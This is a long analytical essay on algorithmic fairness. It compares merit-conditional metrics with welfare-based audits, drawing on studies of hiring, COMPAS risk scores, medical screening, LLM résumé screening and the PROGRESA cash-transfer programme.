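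Cost was a faulty measure of merit here only because the software's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs. An insurer that wanted only to reduce its future spending could have used the same scores and measured its own objective correctly. The unequal treatment of equally sick patients would then follow from the goal, and an audit based on cost would not reveal a problem. The researchers could show that the algorithm failed by its own standard because the health system had stated a goal that most people share.

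### Criteria that change to fit the candidate

Human evaluators, unlike a trained model, can change the criteria after seeing who has applied. The psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen studied this in three experiments, reported in *Constructed Criteria* (2005).

In the first experiment, participants assessed applicants for the post of police chief. Some applicants were streetwise and others well educated, and the researchers varied whether each type was called Michael or Michelle. Participants rated education as more important for a police chief when the man had it than when he lacked it, but they made no such adjustment for the woman. They did not think the woman was less educated or less streetwise than a man with the same record. In the second experiment, which concerned a professorship in women's studies, participants shifted the criteria in favour of the female applicant.

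The third experiment used the police chief job again. Some participants had to state how important each qualification was before they learned the applicant's gender. Among them, the discrimination disappeared, which suggests that changing the criteria had helped cause it.

The experiments used imaginary applicants, but they support an argument for algorithms. A company that trains a model to predict sales commits to a criterion in advance, which prevents it from bending the standard for one candidate, such as by giving education more weight because Michael has a degree. The company can still unfairly choose a criterion that suits the people it already employs. In the experiment, participants fixed their criteria without knowing whom they would help, whereas an employer choosing between sales and tenure as its target may already know that most of its longest-serving staff are men.

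### Accurate sorting in an unequal society

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, considers two moral objections, and accepts only one, that would remain even if the target measured merit well, the goal were good and nobody could manipulate the criteria.

The objection Eidelson accepts concerns what he calls patterned inequality, where disadvantage in a society follows race, gender or another socially important identity. Such a pattern does harm beyond the inequality itself. Stereotypes about a group's skills can be self-fulfilling, as Becker accepted. When disadvantaged people live near each other and know mostly each other, one person's bad luck reduces the opportunities of the rest. Stigma then leads others to accept disadvantaged people's situation as normal. Choosing the applicants who would actually perform best will usually preserve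 the pattern, because people who have had worse opportunities are less likely to be among them.

Eidelson adds that imperfect prediction usually makes matters worse. Good performers from a disadvantaged group tend to have less in common with other good performers, so an employer will find their success harder to predict. Suppose the employer in the running example has only 50 jobs. If it could identify all 90 productive applicants and chose among them at random, group 0 would get about 33 jobs and group 1 about 17. If it instead uses a test that classifies 80% of applicants correctly, those who pass are 86% likely to be productive in group 0 and 63% likely in group 1. An employer that picks the applicants most likely to be productive will therefore fill all 50 jobs from the 56 members of group 0 who passed.

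Imperfect prediction does the extra harm in this example only because the employer can tell the groups apart, as it generally can when it has rich data. If the employer saw only the test results, and nothing that revealed group membership, it would have to choose at random from all 94 people who passed. Group 1 would then get about 20 jobs, more than under perfect prediction.

The other objection, from the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, is that a decision-maker wrongs people by taking an earlier injustice against them, or its effects, as a reason to make them still worse off. Hellman calls this "compounding injustice". On her view, a state deciding on early release has a strong reason not to hold it against a prisoner that he was abused as a child, even if such abuse predicts reoffending. Similarly, an employer may wrong a Black applicant by rejecting her for a low test score if unjust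 schooling caused the low score.

Eidelson replies with a variation on the prison case. Suppose the state uses a personality test that measures violent tendencies, and a prisoner does badly because he was abused as a child. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse, so the state is not exploiting the abuse. In Eidelson's view, the state owes this prisoner what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous. Hellman has answered that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions.

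The choice between these objections affects who has a complaint. Under Hellman's, a rejected applicant has a personal grievance only if the decision compounds an earlier injustice. A minimum height for prison guards excludes many women without compounding any wrong done to them, though it still adds to patterned inequality. Eidelson's objection therefore covers it, but protects applicants mainly because their success would improve the pattern. His objection also depends on consequences. If a bank relaxed its criteria and many of the new borrowers lost their homes, the stricter criteria could be better for the disadvantaged group, despite the larger gap in lending.

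Both objections can apply even when the decision-maker has chosen the right M. The complaint that metrics reinforce the decision-maker's values was weak against a hospital that promotes surgeons by patient survival. But Eidelson's complaint applies even there if unequal training has left one group with fewer of the best surgeons, although patients' need for good surgery may well outweigh it. In *The Long Arc of Fairness*, Schwöbel and Remmers (2022) use Eidelson's argument to criticise metrics such as error-rate balance, which assess fairness by how mistakes are distributed. They imagine a bank that lends only to wealthy people, who are more likely to repay because they have other income if an investment fails. The bank's decisions may be highly accurate, but people from poorer families never get the loan that might have made them wealthier.

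### Advantage across generations

Two groups do not need to start unequal. In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026) model two groups of equal size that start out identical. Each person is either a "high type", with good prospects of success, or a "low type". A college has places for a share α of the whole population, where α is less than half. It admits high types first and fills any remaining places with low types. Within each type, both groups have the same chance of admission, so the college satisfies error-rate balance in every generation. The researchers prove that only one non-random rule meets these conditions and fills every place.

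College makes a person a high type with probability p, whatever their group. In the basic version of the model, a rejected high type remains a high type with a smaller probability, and a rejected low type remains a low type. The next generation inherits these types, and the process repeats.

On average, the two groups end up equal, each with a share αp of high types. If the college has places for 30% of people and p is 0.9, that share is 27%. The model's equations imply that, once the groups are nearly equal, the expected gap shrinks in each generation by the factor

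p(1 − α)/(1 − αp),

which is about 0.86 with these numbers. The gap therefore halves in about five generations. If p is 0.99, halving it takes about 48. The more reliably college leads to success, the longer an old advantage lasts.

Chance also keeps creating new gaps, especially in small populations. When only 10% of people get a place and each group has about ten members, chance alone can put nearly all the high types in one group. With about 100 members in each group, the largest gap over 100 generations is still about half the possible maximum.

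The second version of the model adds what Pokharel and colleagues call an affinity advantage. Members of whichever group has more high types get a small extra chance of success even if the college rejects them, perhaps because successful people help others from their own group find work. Suppose this extra chance is 3 percentage points, with 30% of people admitted and p at 0.9 as before. A simplifying assumption is that rejected high types become low types unless they benefit from the extra chance. The groups then settle at about 35% and 20% high types instead of 27% each, and the leading group holds roughly 62% of the places. If the extra chance is 15 points or more, the trailing group ends up with no high types and no places. The college would still pass an audit for error-rate balance, since it rejects nobody who is better qualified than the people it admits.

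The result was similar in simulations where ability varied continuously and each group had 500 members. A small average bonus for the leading group, equal to 6% of the initial standard deviation in ability, gave it about 60% of admissions in the long run. Adding places reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

The permanent gap depends on the affinity advantage, which the model gives in full to the leading group however small its lead. Pokharel and colleagues cite research on job networks and faculty hiring to show that such effects exist, but they do not estimate how large the effects are in any real college, so the model is a poor guide to how large a gap to expect. They do prove that a college can treat equally qualified people equally in every generation while one group stays behind permanently, even though the groups began with the same abilities.

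### Résumé screening by language models

In all these examples, someone could write down the target, even if they chose it carelessly. But a recruiter who asks a general-purpose language model to rank résumés may never specify one. The prompt might ask for "the strongest candidates" and include a job description. Beyond that, the criteria for ranking come from the model's training on huge amounts of human writing, with whatever assumptions about merit that writing contains.

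One of those assumptions seems to be that successful people went to famous universities. Xiao cites a study in which language models attributed 72% of the roles they generated to graduates of top institutions, compared with 9% in real data. Xiao's own paper is theoretical and does not measure the effect on hiring. Xiao argues that models treat elite degrees and similar signs of privilege as evidence of ability because these signs are easy to recognise in text, even when they have little to do with the skills a job requires.

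Race and gender also affect the results, but not always in the expected direction. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, reviews several earlier audits. In one, models preferred résumés with names associated with white people over those with names associated with Black people in 85% of tests. In another, several leading models gave women higher scores than men but marked down Black men. The researchers suspected that attempts to remove gender bias had left more complicated stereotypes in place. If they are right, the standard that a recruiter gets from a model is a mixture of old social norms and the developer's corrections to them. (Many employers may also use the same model and so share its standard.)

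Webster tested eight widely used AI platforms with matched fictitious résumés and found racial and gender bias that varied with the model, the job and the combination of race and gender. A second experiment used résumés that did not fit the job or were padded with keywords. Several models that had seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. Like the employer who hires by lottery, a system that gives everyone similar scores will treat the groups alike. More capable models may not have this weakness, but they still need a standard for what makes a candidate strong.

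The usual audit does not examine that idea, because researchers compare the scores a model gives to two résumés that are identical apart from the name. If both fictional applicants went to Harvard, the audit will show whether the model scores Emily higher than Lakisha, but not whether it gives Harvard too much weight. Researchers who use this method hold merit fixed, much as a merit-conditional metric does, and accept whichever qualifications the model rewards.

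Prompts do have an advantage over conventional prediction targets, because anyone can read them. An employer could list the job's requirements before any applications arrive, as some of Uhlmann and Cohen's participants had to, and show the list to applicants or a regulator. But the model may not keep to the list. An auditor could check this by replacing the famous university on a résumé with an ordinary one, leaving the name and experience unchanged, and seeing how far the score falls.

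## Judging decisions by their effect on inequality and welfare

Kasy and Abebe's first alternative to merit-conditional metrics is to judge an algorithm by its effect on people's lives. This includes how much a decision matters to an applicant, which can't be learned by changing the university on a résumé to see what a screening model rewards. They ask how an algorithm changes the distribution of Y, the outcome that decision subjects care about, across the whole population, including people who never applied. By this standard, a rule is better if it leaves people better off or less unequal, even if it treats people of equal merit differently.

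### Potential outcomes and welfare weights

Each applicant has two potential outcomes. Y¹ is what happens if the employer hires them, and Y⁰ is what happens if it does not. The actual outcome is

Y = W · Y¹ + (1 − W) · Y⁰.

Someone who would have 900 a week with the job and 400 without it gains 500 by getting it. Nobody observes both figures for the same person, so researchers estimate the gain by comparing similar people who did and did not get the job. Kasy assumes, for simplicity, that giving one person a job does not affect anyone else's outcome.

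An evaluator then has to summarise everyone's outcomes in a single number, ν. This could be a measure of inequality, such as the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) or the gap between two groups' averages. It could also be a measure of welfare that gives more weight to gains by poorer people, such as the average square root of income. A gain of 500 raises the square root of a person's income from 20 to 30 if they started with 400, but only from 40 to about 45.8 if they started with 1,600.

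The welfare weight, ω, is how much ν changes when one person's Y increases slightly. For the welfare measure E[Y^γ/γ], which Kasy and Abebe use with γ below 1, the weight is Y^(γ−1). A person whose Y is 400 then has twice the weight of a person whose Y is 1,600 if γ is 0.5, and 16 times the weight if γ is −1. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) describes two extremes. Benthamite weights are equal for everyone, while Rawlsian weights are zero for everyone except the worst-off person. When ν is the variance of Y, the weight is 2(Y − E[Y]), which is positive for people above the mean, because a gain to them increases inequality, and negative for people below it.

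Kasy and Abebe's main formula gives the effect of a small change in the selection rule:

dν = E[dw(X) · n(X)], with n(x) = E[ω · (Y¹ − Y⁰) | X = x].

Here dw(x) is the change in the chance of selection for people with features x, and n(x) is how much selecting them adds to ν on average. (For gains as large as 500, ω is an average of the weights between Y⁰ and Y¹.)

Suppose 1,000 people apply, including 100 like the poorer person above and 100 like the richer one. The employer raises the first group's chance of a job by five percentage points and lowers the second group's by five, so about five jobs move from richer to poorer applicants. Using square roots, n is 10 for the poorer applicants and 5.8 for the richer ones, which gives

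dν = 0.1 · 0.05 · 10 − 0.1 · 0.05 · 5.8 = 0.021 per applicant.

The effect on profit has the same form, with m(x) − c in place of n(x). If the poorer applicants each bring in 20 more than their wage and the richer ones 50 more, the employer loses 150 in total. The effect on predictive parity depends on whether each new recruit's M is above or below the average for recruits from their group. Of M and Y, therefore, only M affects profit and predictive parity and only Y affects welfare, so a change that improves one of these measures can worsen another.

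### Three fairer rules that increase inequality

Kasy and Abebe give three examples in which a change brings an employer into line with predictive parity but increases inequality and lowers welfare.

In the first, the employer becomes better at predicting merit. In the running example, with a wage of 0.2, an employer that knows only which group people belong to expects everyone to be worth more than the wage and hires all 200. It fails predictive parity because 60% of its recruits from group 0 are productive but only 30% from group 1. If it then learns everyone's merit, it hires only the 90 productive applicants and satisfies predictive parity. If Y is 1 for people with a job and 0 for people without, the variance of Y rises from zero to about 0.25, and the average falls from 1 to 0.45.

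The second example abolishes affirmative action. Half of each group is productive, the employer can see who, and members of group 0 start with an advantage worth 1, so Y = (1 − A) + W. At first the government pays the employer 1 for each recruit from group 1, so it hires everyone from that group and the productive half of group 0. Three quarters of people then have an outcome of 1 and the rest have 2, which gives a variance of about 0.19. When the subsidy ends, the employer hires only productive people. It now satisfies predictive parity, but a quarter of the population has 0, half has 1 and a quarter has 2, so the variance rises to 0.5. (Kasy and Abebe do not count the cost of the subsidy to whoever pays it.)

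The third example, on inequality within a group, returns to the employer that fails predictive parity despite perfect information. Merit is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3 in group 1 and equally likely to be 1 or 2 in group 0, and the employer hires everyone with a merit of at least 1. A new law then requires predictive parity, and the employer complies by no longer hiring people from group 0 whose merit is 1. Outcomes are Y = M + W, so the outcomes in group 0 change from 2 or 3 to 1 or 3.

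The variance in the whole population rises from about 1.2 to 1.6, and all of the increase is within group 0. The gap between the two groups' averages is 0.25 both before and after the law, although group 0 goes from ahead to behind. An auditor who compared only group averages would find the same amount of inequality.

### What happens when the number of jobs is fixed

In all three examples, the fairer rule also gives fewer people a job. The share hired falls from 100% to 45% in the first, from 75% to 50% in the second and from about 88% to 63% in the third. Since having a job improves Y, part of the harm may come from the lost jobs rather than from the rule's fairness. Keeping the number of jobs fixed separates the two effects.

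The first example fails this test. If there are always 90 jobs, 90 people have an outcome of 1 and 110 have 0, whoever is hired, so the variance cannot change. Better prediction even narrows the gap between the groups. An employer who knew only group membership would give all 90 jobs to group 0, which is more productive on average, while one who knew everyone's merit would give 30 of them to group 1.

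The second example does hold. Suppose 200 people apply, 50 in each combination of group and merit, and the employer always fills 100 jobs.

| How the employer fills 100 jobs | Hired from group 0 / group 1 | Productive share of recruits, group 0 / group 1 | Productive people hired | Variance of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires exactly the productive | 50 / 50 | 100% / 100% | 100 | 0.50 |
| Hires half the productive from group 0; all the productive and half the unproductive from group 1 | 25 / 75 | 100% / 67% | 75 | 0.25 |
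| Draws lots, with a 10% chance for group 0 and 90% for group 1 | 10 / 90 | 50% / 50% | 50 | 0.10 |
| Hires everyone from group 1 | 0 / 100 | none hired / 50% | 50 | 0 |

The average of Y is 1 in every row, so only the distribution differs. Moving 25 jobs from group 0 to group 1 halves the variance, but the employer then fails predictive parity and hires 25 fewer productive people.

However, the lottery in the third row satisfies predictive parity and reduces the variance much further, so here the metric conflicts with equality only when the employer also wants productive recruits. Error-rate balance is more restrictive. It requires productive people to have the same chance of being hired in both groups, and unproductive people likewise. Since half of each group is productive, the employer must hire 50 people from each. Then 50 people have an outcome of 2, 50 have 0 and 100 have 1, which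 gives a variance of 0.5 regardless of who is hired within each group. Kasy and Abebe concentrate on predictive parity, but in this example their objection is stronger against error-rate balance.

The third example shows that a fairness rule can increase inequality within a group, but a slightly lower wage reverses the result. The employer could also have complied with the law by hiring everyone, since average merit is 1.5 in both groups. At a wage of 0.7, hiring everyone would earn it 0.80 per applicant, slightly less than the 0.81 it earns by rejecting some applicants. At any wage below two thirds, hiring everyone is more profitable, and the same law would reduce the variance from about 1.2 to 0.75.

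Better prediction can also widen gaps when the number of places is fixed, depending on the less accurate method it is compared with. *The Accuracy Trap* (Moon, Tamura and Guha, 2026) models an agency that can serve only the people with the highest scores. In the simulation, the average score is 0.8 in one group and 0.3 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and the agency serves the top 5%. With accurate scores, it selects 7.4% of the first group and 2.6% of the second. If the scores are mostly noise, the model implies about 5.5% and 4.5%. Noise works like a partial lottery, which gives members of the lower-scoring group a better chance, whereas the employer who knew only group membership used that knowledge to exclude group 1.

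Moon and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added noise to predicted risks of death for American breast cancer patients. With the original predictions, the 5% of patients at highest predicted risk included 8.8% of Black patients and 4.5% of white patients. If selection meant faster treatment, this gap would favour the group at greater risk of dying and might reduce inequality in survival. A gap in W can therefore reduce inequality in Y, which is why Kasy and Abebe measure outcomes instead of decisions.

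### COMPAS as a test case

Kasy and Abebe also apply their approach to real data from the field's best-known dispute, which concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Northpointe, since renamed Equivant, developed COMPAS to score defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, based partly on a questionnaire they complete after arrest. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, which mainly used the scores to decide whether to release defendants before trial. ProPublica matched pretrial defendants to their later arrests and counted any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. By that measure, COMPAS classified about 65% of 7,214 defendants correctly.

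ProPublica objected to the unequal error rates, while Northpointe defended the score on grounds close to predictive parity. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, is a rejoinder to ProPublica's article. Because ProPublica released its data, researchers could easily test new fairness metrics on it, and it became one of the field's standard datasets.

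ProPublica's COMPAS data contained a serious error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept non-reoffenders only if it could follow them for two years, but had kept everyone who reoffended within two years, however recently they had been scored. This wrongly added 998 reoffenders to the sample and raised the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error rates at the centre of the dispute barely changed, because each is a percentage of either reoffenders or non-reoffenders. But the mistake inflated the rates Northpointe relied on, which were the shares of high scorers who reoffended.

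Kasy and Abebe set W = 1 when a defendant's score is above 4. M is whether the defendant reoffended within two years, and Y is days in jail, so here selection harms the defendant. They compare the actual scores with two hypothetical alternatives. Under "affirmative action", each Black defendant's score is one point lower and each white defendant's is one point higher. Under "perfect predictability", everyone who went on to reoffend has a score of 10 and everyone else has a score of 1.

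They use a causal forest to predict jail time under each scenario. This machine-learning method estimates how a treatment's effect varies with people's features, which here are race, sex, age, juvenile offences, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

| | Affirmative action | Actual scores | Perfect predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black / white defendants with a score above 4 | 49% / 47% | 59% / 35% | 52% / 40% |
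| Black / white high scorers who reoffended | 67% / 55% | 64% / 60% | 100% / 100% |
| Average days in jail, Black / white | 49.1 / 36.9 | 53.0 / 29.5 | 65.9 / 42.9 |
| Racial gap in average days | 12.2 | 23.5 | 23.0 |
| Average days in jail, all defendants | 44.2 | 43.6 | 56.7 |
| Interquartile range in days | 23.8 | 25.0 | 59.9 |

The gap in reoffending among high scorers shrinks from 12 points to 4 and then to zero, so each scenario comes closer to predictive parity than the one before. Kasy and Abebe conclude that inequality increases at each step, both between and within racial groups. Their figures only partly support this. The racial gap in jail time almost doubles at the first step but does not grow at the second. Inequality among individuals, measured by the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles), hardly changes at the first step and more than doubles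 at the second.

The share of defendants with high scores stays at 48% or 49%, so these results avoid the problem in the three examples, where the fairer rule selected fewer people. Yet Kasy and Abebe do not explain why average jail time rises by 13 days under perfect predictability. One possible reason is that this scenario gives everyone a score of 1 or 10, while many actual scores lie in between. If a 10 leads to much more jail time than a 6, some of the extra jail time and inequality would come from more extreme scores rather than more accurate ones. The scenario also gives too many people a 10, since Kasy and Abebe's reoffending rates of 52% and 40% are close to those in ProPublica's uncorrected data.

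The estimates also rest on what Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption, that among defendants with the same recorded features, the score is unrelated to anything else that affects jail time. COMPAS uses answers to many questions that are not among those features, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that, according to Northpointe, several of its risk factors are missing from the data. An unstable home life, for example, could raise a defendant's score and also make a judge less willing to grant release. The causal forest would then attribute to the score some jail time that the judge would have imposed anyway.

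*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* reports advice against using COMPAS to demonstrate new methods, because readers may mistake the results for findings about criminal justice. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) reports a similar warning from Bao and colleagues, who point out that there is no reliable record of who actually committed further crimes. Kasy and Abebe's table is best read as an illustration of how to use their method, and is weak evidence about what changing the scores would do in Broward County.

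### How to audit for inequality

Kasy and Abebe turn the method into a procedure for auditors:

1. Choose the outcome Y, the measure of inequality or welfare ν, and the population. They suggest reporting the effect on every percentile of the distribution as a default, so that readers can judge it by their own values.
2. For each person in the data, calculate the influence function, which is how much ν would change if there were slightly more people with that person's outcome. For the variance it is (Y − E[Y])² − Var(Y).
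3. Estimate how selection changes this quantity for people with each set of features, which gives n(x).
4. For each person, work out how much the new algorithm changes their chance of selection compared with the old one.
5. Multiply the results of the third and fourth steps, average them over the sample, and multiply by the share of the population that the algorithm makes decisions about.

The third step is the hardest. If an employer hires everyone with certain features and no one else, the auditor has no similar people to compare. Kasy acknowledges this problem for algorithms that leave nothing to chance. The employer would need to make some decisions at random, such as by drawing lots among applicants close to the cutoff. Even this would provide evidence only about those applicants.

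The last step matters when the population is large. In the earlier example, moving five jobs to poorer applicants raised the welfare measure by 0.021 per applicant. If those 1,000 applicants live in a city of 100,000 people, the increase is about 0.0002 per resident. Each of a thousand employers could pass such an audit because its own effect on inequality is negligible, even if their combined effect is large.

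### Fairness constraints that harm the people they protect

Kasy and Abebe's examples are hypothetical, but other researchers have found similar conflicts in medical data. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) used survey data on 18,000 Americans to estimate each person's risk of diabetes. Earlier research suggested that screening does more good than harm only for patients whose risk is above 1.5%, because tests cost money and require time off work. By this rule, doctors should screen 93% of Asian patients, 90% of Hispanic patients, 88% of Black patients and 76% of white patients.

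To satisfy demographic parity while screening 85% of patients overall, doctors must lower the risk cutoff for white patients to about 1% and raise it for Asian patients to about 2.5%. Some white patients then have a test they would be better off without, and some Asian patients with a risk of 2% miss one they need. Equalising the share of diabetics who go unscreened has much the same effect, since it requires cutoffs of 0.9% and 2.5%.

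Leaving race out of the calculation also does harm. The estimate for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 falls to 1.15%, although the true risk for such patients is close to 2%. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a beneficial test, and about 9% of white patients would have an unnecessary one.

These constraints harm people because screening is not scarce. Doctors can offer a test to everyone who would benefit, so denying one to an Asian patient helps no one else. In hiring, turning down one applicant usually makes room for another. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues have therefore shown that equal rates can be a bad aim in medicine, but not whether they are a bad aim in hiring.

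Hu and Chen prove a more general result about support vector machines, classifiers that in their simplest form separate applicants with a straight boundary. They count a group as better off when more of its members receive a favourable decision, and show that slightly tightening a fairness constraint can make both groups worse off. This can happen because the algorithm meets the constraint in whatever way loses the least accuracy, which may mean raising the bar for everyone. Kasy and Abebe's third employer is a milder case, because when it responds to the law, group 0 loses jobs and group 1 gains nothing.

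A regulator can also misjudge what people want. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) finds that a constraint helps the disadvantaged group if the same group is disadvantaged under both the benefits the regulator assumes and the benefits people actually experience. Otherwise, the constraint can make that group worse off. The welfare standard carries the same risk, because an auditor who measures Y by income may misjudge a group whose members mainly want regular hours.

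### Who chooses the outcome and the weights?

Kasy and Abebe criticise merit-conditional metrics for adopting the decision-maker's values, but the welfare standard also depends on someone's values. Kasy lists some of the choices, including whether the evaluator should count only citizens or also future generations and animals, and whether Y should measure legal rights, resources, opportunities or the lives people actually lead. Different measures can also support opposite conclusions. In the COMPAS study, a critic of perfect predictability could cite the interquartile range, while a defender could point out that the racial gap fell slightly. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025) recommend the welfare approach in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, but acknowledge that critics call welfare economics subjective and object to its comparisons of one person's well-being with another's.

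The best reply is that other standards involve the same choices without stating them. Rosenfeld and Xu show that even maximising accuracy implicitly gives each person's correct prediction equal value, although a mistake may harm one person far more than another. Kasy and Abebe use the same idea to infer welfare weights from an organisation's decisions. If an auditor states that a gain to someone on 400 counts twice as much as a gain to someone on 1,600, people can at least dispute the number.

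Members of the public will not all choose the same weights. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues imagined a city that pays for defendants' rides to court, where Black residents live further away and their rides cost more. Spending the budget to maximise court appearances would produce 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half the rides would produce 710. Only 19% of 144 Americans surveyed chose the most efficient policy. The most common choice was an equal split, but many people preferred something else.

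Weights also affect behaviour. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that if a system gives more to people with greater needs, people have a reason to exaggerate theirs. An employer that favoured applicants on low incomes could therefore end up favouring those who were best at appearing poor.

### Responsibility, desert and the people left out

Y records how people's lives go but not why. In the table of 100 jobs, the employer achieves perfect equality by hiring everyone from group 1, including 50 unproductive people, and rejecting 50 productive people from group 0. Mulligan, who holds that the best-qualified applicant deserves the job, would say that the employer wronged the 50 productive people it rejected. Someone who cares little about merit might agree, if they think it unjust to reject people because of their group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that a fairness constraint can be an end in itself,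 not just a means to better outcomes. On that view, evidence that a constraint lowers welfare is relevant but doesn't settle whether to use it.

Kasy and Abebe can accommodate some of this, because their welfare weights may depend on a person's features as well as on Y. An evaluator could give more weight to people whose disadvantages come from their parents' poverty than to people who turned down an education. But the evaluator would then need a theory of desert to decide what people are responsible for, and much of the disagreement about merit is over that question. Weights that ignore responsibility avoid this problem but will often conflict with common moral beliefs.

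A more practical problem with the bail example is that Y is the time defendants spend in jail, so releasing more of them always counts as an improvement, even if some commit violent crimes. Kasy and Abebe's procedure could include potential victims in the population and their safety in Y, but the COMPAS study does neither. Similarly, a welfare audit of a hospital's promotions would reach absurd conclusions if it counted surgeons' salaries but ignored the effects on patients. M often matters to someone other than the decision-maker, and an evaluator who then considers only decision subjects leaves out the main reason for selecting on merit.

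### What a private firm owes

A public body can reasonably treat reducing inequality as part of its job. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021) builds on Kasy and Abebe by considering decision-makers whose objective is to reduce a disparity. Its case study is the funding of New York City's public schools. Another example is a hiring committee that wants more applications from an under-represented gender and has to decide which career fairs to attend. That choice changes who applies, and the committee can still hire on merit.

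Most employers have aims other than reducing inequality or raising welfare. The employer that moved five jobs to poorer applicants lost 150 in profit, and its owner could reasonably object that redistribution is the government's responsibility. Taxes and benefits reach everyone, while a firm can help only the few people who apply. A firm that does so may also lose business to competitors that don't.

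Kasy partly addresses this by suggesting a hybrid standard, a weighted average of the decision-maker's profit and the welfare of the people it decides about. Suppose each unit of profit counts for 0.1 and each unit of welfare, measured by square roots of income, counts for 1. Moving the five jobs then adds about 21 points for welfare and subtracts 15 for lost profit, so it is worth doing. If profit counts for 0.2, the lost profit subtracts 30 and the move is not worth doing. Someone still has to decide how much weight the owner's interests get.

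The firm does not have to make that decision. Rosenfeld and Xu argue that when a platform pursues its own goals, protecting welfare requires a third party, such as a government, to align the platform's incentives with society's preferences. The subsidy in Kasy and Abebe's second example does this. The employer still maximises profit, but the payment for each recruit from group 1 makes it profitable to hire people it would otherwise reject. A welfare audit could help the government set the payment without the firm having to calculate anyone's welfare.

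## Who chooses the objective

A government that pays firms to hire from group 1 has to decide whose gains matter and how much, just as an employer does when it defines merit. Kasy and Abebe's second alternative to merit-conditional metrics is to ask who gets to make such choices. They ask who owns and controls the data about people, and who picks the algorithm and its objective. In their view, the answers depend on history and politics rather than technical necessity, so they could have been different.

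### What a decision implies about whose welfare counts

Welfare weights can tell a planner whom to select. Kasy and Abebe reverse the calculation. They take an organisation's selections as given and work out which weights would make those selections the best choice. If each selection costs c, a planner selects people with features x when their weighted average gain exceeds the cost:

ω(x) · E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | X = x] > c.

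Dividing by the average gain shows that the weight must be at least c/gain for anyone the organisation selects and at most c/gain for anyone it refuses.

Suppose an agency runs a training course that costs 10 per place. It accepts an applicant who would gain 20 and refuses one who would gain 40. The weight on the first applicant's gain is then at least 0.5, and the weight on the second's is at most 0.25. Whatever the agency says about its aims, it has acted as though a gain to the first applicant counted at least twice as much as the same gain to the second.

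If the agency had instead accepted the applicant who would gain 40 and refused the other, the weight for the accepted applicant would be at least 0.25 and the weight for the refused applicant at most 0.5. A weight of 0.4 for both would fit these limits, so the decisions would show no sign of favouritism. When costs are equal, the method reveals unequal weights only if the agency has refused someone who would have gained more than someone it accepted.

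Kasy and Abebe suggest that these weights are one measure of people's effective social power. This is doubtful when the decision-maker is a firm. An employer that maximises profit hires when m(x) > c, and a planner would make exactly the same decisions with the weights

ω(x) = m(x) / E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | X = x].

Suppose the weekly wage is 800 and two applicants would each bring in 900. One already has a decent job and would gain 100 a week by moving, while the other is unemployed and would gain 500. The employer hires both without knowing or caring what they would gain. But the first applicant's weight is 9 and the second's is 1.8, so the applicant who needs the job less gets five times the weight.

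The weight rises with the quality of a worker's alternatives, which one could call power, since people with good alternatives can bargain harder. It also rises with the money the worker brings in, and a profitable worker may have no influence at all. A delivery rider who gets every shift from a scheduling algorithm could have a high weight but no say in how it assigns them. The firm's owners do have a say, but they have no weight because the algorithm doesn't select them. For a profit-maximising firm, then, the weights show how useful people are to the firm relative to what they would gain, not who chose the objective.

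### What an anti-poverty programme valued

Implied weights are more informative when an organisation is supposed to serve the people it selects. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) developed a method for such cases and applied it to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began giving cash to poor households in 1997. PROGRESA used a poverty score to prioritise households.

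A policy may rank poor households first because it gives them more weight. Equal weights would produce the same ranking if poor households benefited more from the money, and weights that favour the rich could also produce it if poor households benefited much more.

The method therefore starts by estimating how much each household benefits. PROGRESA reached 506 villages in stages, in a random order, so researchers could compare villages that had joined with villages that were still waiting. They estimated the effects on consumption, child health and school attendance. They then looked for the values that best explained the ranking, on the assumption that helping household i contributes

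ω(xᵢ) · (Σⱼ βⱼ Δvᵢⱼ + α)

to welfare. Here Δvᵢⱼ is the effect on outcome j, βⱼ is how much the policy values that outcome, and α is any value in helping the household regardless of the measured effects. The method allows for some mistakes in the ranking. In its full form, it also needs characteristics that affect how much a household benefits but not how much weight it gets, since otherwise the two explanations are hard to separate.

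A household's implied weight depends on how much it benefits from a transfer. If a transfer does 3 units of good for an indigenous household and 2 for another, and the programme gives them equal priority, the indigenous household's implied weight is two thirds of the other's.

According to VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), by the same researchers, PROGRESA ranked indigenous households about 60% higher than others. But these households benefited so much more from the programme that the ranking implied no extra weight for them, and possibly slightly less than others received. The programme did give extra weight to poorer and larger households and to those whose head had less education. It also gave more weight to consumption than the households themselves did. The Mexican residents whom the researchers surveyed in 2023 had broadly similar values, except that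 they would have given indigenous households extra weight.

Choosing a different outcome could have completely changed the ranking of households. Björkegren and colleagues calculate that a policymaker who cared only about schooling should have given priority to richer households.

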